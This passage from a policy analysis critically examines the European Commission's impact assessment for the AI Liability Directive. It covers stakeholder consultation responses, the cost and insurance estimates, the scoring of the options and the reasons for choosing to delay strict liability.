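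Some of these arguments had already appeared between 30 June and 28 July 2021, when 34 stakeholders, most of them from the technology industry, commented on the inception document. The European Commission reports that most industry representatives thought a reversed burden of proof would deter innovation. But one NGO argued that it would encourage producers to prevent defects, and that customers would pay more for products they had reason to trust. This argument is plausible where customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, but weaker when the victim is a passer-by who did not choose the product.

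Producers also objected that they could not foresee every use or misuse of an AI system and should not be strictly liable for all of them. Medical technology companies argued that AI only supports health professionals, who make the final decision and should be responsible for it. The Commission thought this confirmed its decision to leave advisory systems out. But the companies had an interest in that outcome, since it directs patients' claims towards doctors.

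Consumer groups mainly argued that the existing rules did not work. BEUC (2022), the European consumer organisation, wrote in its consultation paper that the complexity, opacity and autonomy of digital goods often leave consumers "empty-handed" when something goes wrong. Consumer representatives at the 2020 webinars had wanted victims to have to prove only their damage, arguing that businesses hold the relevant information. They also opposed caps on compensation and any defences for the liable party.

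The technology industry denied that there was a problem to solve. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2021) found no evidence that the existing rules prevented consumers from obtaining compensation for damage caused by digital products. It considered strict liability unsuitable for software and warned that extending it to updates would discourage companies from maintaining their products. It added that reversing the burden of proof could encourage frivolous and fraudulent claims. This objection is weaker against the rebuttable presumptions in option 1.

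Other business groups took similar positions. *Civil liability* (2022), from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), rejected any legislative change on AI liability, whether in the PLD or a new law. BusinessEurope's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (2022) described the PLD as flexible and future-proof, but accepted that guidance could clarify how it applied to embedded software. After the Commission published its proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2022), another technology association, pointed out that there were very few AI lawsuits.

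The Commission had conceded much the same about court cases. But one would also expect few lawsuits if victims did not sue because they could not prove their claims. The shortage of cases supports delaying strict liability more than it supports the conclusion that the existing rules work.

Academic respondents sought a compromise. Some suggested defining duties of care more precisely or introducing rebuttable presumptions when someone breached them, which is close to what the Commission proposed. Their views were not entirely independent of the Commission's evidence. Bernhard Koch, first author of the *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* (Koch, Borghetti and colleagues), had also co-written the comparative study on which the Commission relied. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) note in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that members of the Commission's 2019 expert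 group used the institute's response to repeat one of that group's positions.

### What insurers said

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, replied that general liability policies already covered most material damage caused by AI. The German Insurance Association said the voluntary market "works well". Insurers also told the European Commission that they lacked statistics on accidents and losses, which could initially raise premiums.

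Insurers already covered a risk that they could not yet price accurately, but voluntary insurance lets them exclude uncertain risks or limit how much they pay. The Commission recognised that compulsory insurance would partly prevent this, so the lack of data is a stronger objection to compulsory insurance than to insuring AI at all.

The Commission drew a less convincing conclusion from another question about insurance. Among businesses, 31% agreed that a defendant would probably have liability insurance if claims were easier to prove, 11% disagreed and 31% were neutral. The Commission wrote that these results "point clearly" to option 3 as closest to the market's views. Option 3 included a later review of strict liability, and answers about who would be insured do not show whether businesses wanted that review.

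### Why businesses were more sceptical

The European Commission said that businesses had answered mainly as potential defendants and had overlooked that they could be victims too. It added that an interest in preserving gaps in compensation "should not define public policy". This explanation is plausible and fits the more favourable answers from small companies. However, a business with a financial interest in opposing a rule can still be right that the evidence for the rule is thin.

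Businesses also had mixed views on EU action. Of 85 businesses, 23 expected extra costs if the existing liability rules stayed as they were, while 46 expected at least some if member states adapted their rules to AI in different ways. This suggests that businesses worried more about differing new national laws than about the current law. The Commission sometimes made the concern about current law look larger by reporting figures for only part of the group. It reported that 82% of businesses that perceived legal uncertainty expected additional costs, but only 27 of the 85 perceived it, so the 82% was about 22 companies and associations.

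The Commission also asked respondents to rank eight options, from no EU action to various combinations of measures. Six of the eight involved changes to national liability rules, and 75% of respondents put one of these six first, the same percentage that random choice would have produced. The average ranks, where 1 is best and 8 is worst, are more informative. No EU action came last with 5.87, and the other seven options all fell between 4.03 and 4.44. Respondents as a whole wanted the EU to act but had no clear favourite among the other options. Only two citizens put no EU action first, compared with 32% of businesses.

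### The member states' reluctance to take a position

Five ministries, from Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia and Finland, answered the questionnaire. The Commission held a workshop for all member states on 1 February 2022. Most states took no clear position and, according to the Commission, were waiting for negotiations on a legislative proposal.

Some governments at the workshop thought their national liability rules were flexible enough for AI. A few were sceptical about easing the burden of proof, while others were open to better access to information and targeted changes. Several wanted to limit the rules to highly autonomous or opaque systems. One government suggested reassessing the need for strict liability once AI products had reached the market, which is essentially what option 3 provides for. Two had opposed harmonised strict liability in their consultation responses. Those that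 commented on insurance thought that if the EU introduced strict liability, it should consider making insurance compulsory, but should first check whether insurers offered the necessary cover.

The Commission expected governments to resist a reversed burden of proof and full harmonisation, but most of them had told it little to support that expectation.

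## How the options were costed, scored and chosen

The Commission could not calculate most of the effects of its options. Most of the AI products it had in mind were not on the market, so nobody had statistics on the damage they caused, and businesses could not say what legal uncertainty cost them. Two attempts to obtain better figures failed because insurers could not or would not share the data needed to model premiums, and governments had not described their plans in enough detail to model how differing liability laws reduce trade. The remaining estimates combine a little data with many assumptions.

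The table gives the main estimates from the European Commission's impact assessment. Option 1 would ease the burden of proof, option 2 would add strict liability for certain uses of AI, and option 3 would ease that burden first and review strict liability later. Options 1 and 3 share a column because the Commission estimated only the first stage of option 3.

| Estimate | Options 1 and 3 | Option 2 | Option 2 with compulsory insurance |
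|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the value of the EU's AI market in 2025 | EUR 500 million to 1.1 billion | No separate estimate | No separate estimate |
| Average saving for the victim per case | EUR 2,000 | EUR 2,500 | EUR 2,500 |
| Added cost for a defendant business per case | EUR 200 to 1,600 | EUR 100 to 1,500 | EUR 100 to 1,500 |
| Rise in annual liability insurance premiums | EUR 5.35 to 16.1 million | EUR 8.89 to 26.84 million | EUR 12.44 to 37.57 million |

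### The gain in market value

Deloitte estimated that legal uncertainty and differing national rules would affect EUR 10.2 to 21.3 billion of the EU's AI market in 2025. The Commission assumed that easing the burden of proof would increase this amount by 5%, a gain of EUR 500 million to 1.1 billion. It acknowledged that the size of the affected market does not measure how much business the liability problems prevent, so the estimated gain depends on the assumed 5%.

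That percentage came from Deloitte's estimate that EU action would increase affected cross-border trade by 5 to 7% in six uses of AI: vehicles, drones and delivery robots, traffic management, warehouse robots, medical diagnosis, and lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. But Deloitte had modelled only packages that combined an eased burden of proof with strict liability. The Commission chose the bottom of the range to allow for this, then applied it to every affected sector and not only to cross-border trade. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) presents the 5 to 7% as the effect of EU action on liability, without mentioning that the estimate assumed strict liability.

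The Commission argued that the figure was still relevant to option 1. It said that Deloitte had attributed the benefits mainly to greater legal certainty and less fragmentation, which easing the burden of proof would also bring, and that strict liability would apply to only a few products. However, those products make up much of what Deloitte modelled. Vehicles and drones, the Commission's own examples of products that might need strict liability, account for EUR 1.67 billion of the EUR 2.99 billion of affected production in Deloitte's projection for 2029. Medical diagnosis accounts for another third, although the Commission had excluded systems that only advise doctors. Option 1 might still produce a gain of 5%, but Deloitte's study is weak evidence that it would.

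If the effect were only 1%, the gain would be about EUR 100 to 210 million. This is still far more than the estimated rise in insurance premiums, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because market value measures sales without subtracting production costs. The 2025 date is also unrealistic, because a directive proposed in September 2022, with two years for national implementation, could hardly have had its full effect by then.

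The European Parliament's research service had produced much larger figures in 2020: EUR 54.8 billion by 2030 from faster research and development, and EUR 498.8 billion with fewer accidents and other benefits included. The Commission called this work inconclusive and said it did not relate to defined options, but still cited it as a guide to the order of magnitude. The figures are of little use for that purpose because they are roughly 50 to 1,000 times the Commission's own.

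### The cost of bringing a claim

To estimate the cost of proof, Deloitte asked legal experts in more than a dozen countries what a victim would pay for technical expertise in cases with and without AI. The average difference was EUR 4,149. The Commission assumed that option 1 would save victims at least half of this, or about EUR 2,000 per case, and that option 2 would save at least 60%, or about EUR 2,500.

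The estimates behind the average differ greatly between countries. In France they were EUR 15,000 to 75,000 with AI and EUR 10,000 to 50,000 without it, while in Slovakia they were EUR 400 and EUR 300. By the Commission's method, option 1 would save a French victim about EUR 7,500 and a Slovak victim EUR 50.

The Commission assumed that part of the saving would become a cost for the defendant: 10% for a provider that understands its own system, and up to 80% for a small company that uses a system it does not understand. The total cost of a case would therefore fall by EUR 400 to 1,800. Under option 2, only 5 to 60% of the saving would become a cost for defendants, because a strictly liable company gains nothing by paying an expert to show that it was careful. On these assumptions, option 2 would be slightly cheaper for both sides.

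The Commission noted that these figures leave out victims who would not have sued under the existing rules. The omission matters because those victims were the main reason for easing the burden of proof.

### The rise in insurance premiums

The Commission could not estimate how much more compensation companies would pay, so it used insurance premiums as a substitute. It calculated the increase under option 1 as follows:

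1. The AI market was worth EUR 3.5 to 10.7 billion in 2020, in an EU economy of about EUR 14 trillion. The same share of the EUR 42 billion paid for general liability insurance is roughly EUR 10.6 to 32.2 million.
2. Insurers without accident data would charge more for AI, so the Commission doubled this to about EUR 21 to 64 million.
3. It kept only a third, about EUR 7.1 to 21.5 million, because in other cases the facts would be clear or strict liability would already apply.
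4. It assumed that option 1 would raise these premiums by 15%, or about EUR 1.1 to 3.2 million.
5. It multiplied the increase by five to allow for the growth of the AI market by 2025, which gives about EUR 5.35 to 16.1 million.

In the main text, the Commission gives the first amount and the 15% but not the full calculation. The annex explains why the published result is higher than 15% of the first amount, which would be only EUR 1.6 to 4.8 million. The annex mistakenly gives AI's share of the economy as 0.002 to 0.007%, about a tenth of the correct figures, but the amounts in euros reflect the correct share.

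The 15% is a judgement, as are the Commission's assumptions of 25% for option 2 and 35% for option 2 with compulsory insurance. The Commission reasoned that courts could often ease the burden of proof already, that option 1 created no new grounds for liability, and that clearer law would offset part of the increase, but these reasons do not determine a particular percentage. Even a large error would not change the overall picture, because ten times the upper figure would still be less than 0.4% of all general liability premiums.

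The European Commission made a similar comparison and called the increase insignificant, at 0.013 to 0.04% of those premiums, but most of the companies paying them have little to do with AI. The Commission assumed that a company whose AI activities were affected would pay 15% more for that part of its cover.

Even with compulsory insurance, option 2 would add at most EUR 21.5 million a year to the cost of option 1. Part of this would compensate victims who would otherwise bear the loss themselves. In assessing option 1, the Commission treated shifting losses away from victims as the purpose of liability law, not as an undue burden, and the same reasoning applies to option 2. The estimated costs are therefore little reason to reject strict liability.

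### The robot vacuum cleaner model

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, provided a more detailed estimate for one product. Bruno Carballa-Smichowski and Nestor Duch-Brown used sales data from six EU countries for 2015 to 2019 to model how consumers choose between vacuum cleaners. In their model a consumer first picks a category, such as robot or upright, and then a particular machine. The average value that consumers place on machine *j* is

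δ<sub>j</sub> = x<sub>j</sub>β − αp<sub>j</sub> + ξ<sub>j</sub>

where x<sub>j</sub> stands for its features, p<sub>j</sub> for its price and ξ<sub>j</sub> for qualities missing from the data. The weights β and α measure how much features and price matter to buyers.

The researchers then simulated three effects of easing the burden of proof. Greater legal certainty would raise δ for robots by 3 to 6%, and greater trust would raise it by 4 to 6%. Owners would also be more likely to have to compensate a visitor injured by the robot, which the model treats as a price increase of EUR 0.92 to 1.84. Across the EU, the three effects combined would benefit consumers by EUR 11.5 to 19.1 million and raise total welfare, which also includes sellers' profits and compensation for victims, by EUR 30.1 to 53.7 million.

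The percentages came from Kantar's behavioural study, in which people were willing to pay 6% more for a smart lawnmower if it included third-party liability insurance. The JRC took this as the value of legal certainty. But insurance protects owners from having to pay compensation, whereas option 1 would make them more likely to have to pay it, so people who value the insurance may dislike option 1.

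Kantar found that people with more trust in AI products were willing to pay less for them, and suggested that these people associated trustworthy products with prices they could not afford. The JRC therefore used the expected likelihood of compensation instead of trust. This choice is understandable, but Kantar's finding does not support the Commission's argument that more trust would increase demand. Compensation and insurance are also closely related, so the model may count some of the benefit twice.

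To estimate the cost of compensation, the researchers used American home insurance claims, which averaged about EUR 18 per household per year, and assumed that robot vacuum cleaners would account for 5 to 10% of them. According to the model, this extra cost would reduce consumers' welfare by EUR 2.3 to 4.6 million but benefit sellers and victims by EUR 9.5 to 19 million. It is hard to see how shifting a cost from one group to another could produce such a large net gain, especially as the researchers expected sellers' profits to fall. Without this effect, the total gain would be about EUR 23 to 39 million.

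### How the options scored

The Commission had few reliable figures, so it compared the options mainly by scoring them from −5 to +5 relative to no EU action.

| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Preventing fragmentation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting victims and increasing trust | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence with other law | 4 | 3 | 4 |
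| Proportionality | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **24** | **21** | **24** |

Option 2 lost a point for legal certainty because the Commission could not yet define precisely which products strict liability would cover. It lost another for coherence, partly because safety rules for autonomous vehicles and drones were not yet in place and partly because conventional machines doing the same work might not be subject to strict liability. It lost a third for proportionality because easing the burden of proof might be enough. Uncertainty about future products contributed to all three deductions, so the Commission to some extent counted the same objection more than once.

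The European Commission also gave option 2 little credit for its advantages in the scoring. It wrote that strict liability could protect victims "even more effectively" than eased proof, but gave both options a 4 for protection. It acknowledged that member states might adopt different strict liability rules under option 1, yet scored the two options equally on preventing fragmentation. With a 5 on each of these criteria, option 2 would have scored 23, almost level with the others. However, the Commission's detailed explanation gives option 2 a 3 for efficiency, while the summary table gives it a 4. Using the lower score would reduce the published total to 20.

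The Commission checked the ranking by changing the weights of the criteria. No set of weights could have put option 2 first, because it did not score higher than option 1 on any criterion. One check gave coherence and proportionality 30% each, which widened the gap because option 2 had lost points on both.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

Options 1 and 3 had received different scores in the draft impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022), the Commission's internal body that checks the quality of such drafts, discussed it on 6 April 2022 and gave it a "positive with reservations" opinion. The Board found "significant shortcomings" and required DG JUST to correct them before consulting other Commission departments.

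One of the Board's objections was that options 1 and 3 appeared identical, since the Commission could review either of them once it had better evidence. The Board asked the Commission to consider whether option 3 was still relevant and, if it kept the option, to make it differ in substance from option 1. It also said that scoring them differently for effectiveness, efficiency or coherence "lacks credibility". In response, the Commission equalised the scores. It kept option 3, explaining that the review would be geared towards new measures and reflect Parliament's wish for strict liability. This gave option 3 a political purpose, but its immediate measures and estimated effects remained the same as option 1's.

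The Board also criticised the Commission for omitting Parliament's proposal to reverse the burden of proof. The Commission added its reasons for preferring presumptions but did not cost or score a reversal, so readers cannot see how it would have compared with the three options.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had a more fundamental objection to the estimates. It noted that Deloitte had not modelled the Commission's options, and it was not convinced that the benefits for businesses would exceed the costs. It described the benefits of legal certainty and reduced fragmentation as unquantified, although the draft already contained the estimate of EUR 500 million to 1.1 billion. It also observed that the Commission's conclusion seemed to contradict what businesses had said.

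In response, the Commission acknowledged the mismatch with Deloitte's study and explained why it still considered the results relevant. It did not change its main estimates for the preferred option. It also maintained that uncertainty about the existing rules cost businesses more than adapting to option 1 would, but gave no figure for the cost of uncertainty.

The Board also wanted the Commission to take more account of the AI Act, because safer products should cause less damage and reduce the need for compensation. The Commission said its studies had considered this effect, but only qualitatively. If the AI Act prevented many accidents, both the benefits of easier claims and the rise in premiums would be smaller than estimated.

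### Why option 3 won the tie

Since options 1 and 3 scored the same, the Commission called the choice between them political. It gave two reasons for choosing option 3. Parliament had asked for both easier proof and strict liability, and only option 3 mentioned both in the legislation. Option 3 also took account of the support for strict liability among citizens, consumer organisations, NGOs and researchers, without immediately imposing it on businesses, most of which opposed it.

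The Commission delayed strict liability for more practical reasons. The review would gather accident data and evidence of remaining gaps, and the Commission expected to know more later about who controlled the products and which safety rules applied to them. If it then proposed strict liability, it could define the scope more precisely and take businesses' concerns into account.

These are reasonable grounds for waiting, but most would also have supported choosing option 1 and making a new proposal later. The review clause added little beyond a public commitment that Parliament might value.

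### The case against waiting

Parliament later commissioned its own review of the Commission's work. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, it did so after criticism from various stakeholders. Parliament's research service published the review in September 2024, after work on the proposal had paused until the AI Act was adopted, according to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*.

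Hacker (2024) found that the Commission had not explored the options fully and had provided only an abridged cost-benefit analysis, particularly of strict liability. The Commission's estimates support this criticism. It calculated higher insurance costs for option 2, which included strict liability, but no separate market gain, even though Deloitte's estimated market gain of 5 to 7% came from packages that resembled option 2 more than option 1.

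Hacker discussed a mixed system of fault-based and strict liability and recommended replacing the AI directive with a general regulation on software liability. This would avoid treating AI differently from other software and so address part of the Commission's concern about coherence. It would still treat software-driven machines differently from conventional ones, and it would require a much larger change to national law.

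The European Commission recognised that waiting could also hurt victims, because any gap in compensation left by easier proof would remain while it gathered evidence. The best argument for waiting is that most member states already had strict liability for the use of products such as autonomous vehicles and drones, so many of the people most at risk would have had a claim in the meantime. But this also weakens the case that strict liability was too uncertain to introduce, since these products were the most likely candidates for it.

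The delay would most affect people harmed by newer products that national rules do not clearly cover. The Commission gave the example of a Belgian company that wants to operate cleaning robots the size of small cars in four neighbouring countries. Option 2 could have made clear that strict liability applied in all four, which would have helped victims and let the company plan its insurance. Uncertainty about which products to list was a reason to keep the list short, but the Commission could perhaps still have included a few.

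The argument about missing insurance data is also weaker than it appears. When estimating the cost of option 1, the Commission expected the shortage of data to "dissipate quickly" and insurers to offer cover at moderate prices, but it treated the same shortage as a reason to postpone option 2. The shortage could matter more under option 2, because a company that cannot find compulsory insurance may be unable to operate at all. However, that is a stronger reason to delay the insurance requirement than to delay strict liability, which the Commission had costed separately.

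The missing data might still not have been available by the time of the review. Successful claims would provide little information about accidents where the victim could not prove fault and never sued. The Commission also planned to use other sources, including incident reports under the AI Act, reports from member states and a review of the Motor Insurance Directive. But the AI Act's requirements did not apply directly to autonomous vehicles and drones, two of the main candidates for strict liability. The motor insurance review would cover vehicles, while information on drones would depend largely on national reports and on safety rules that did not yet exist.
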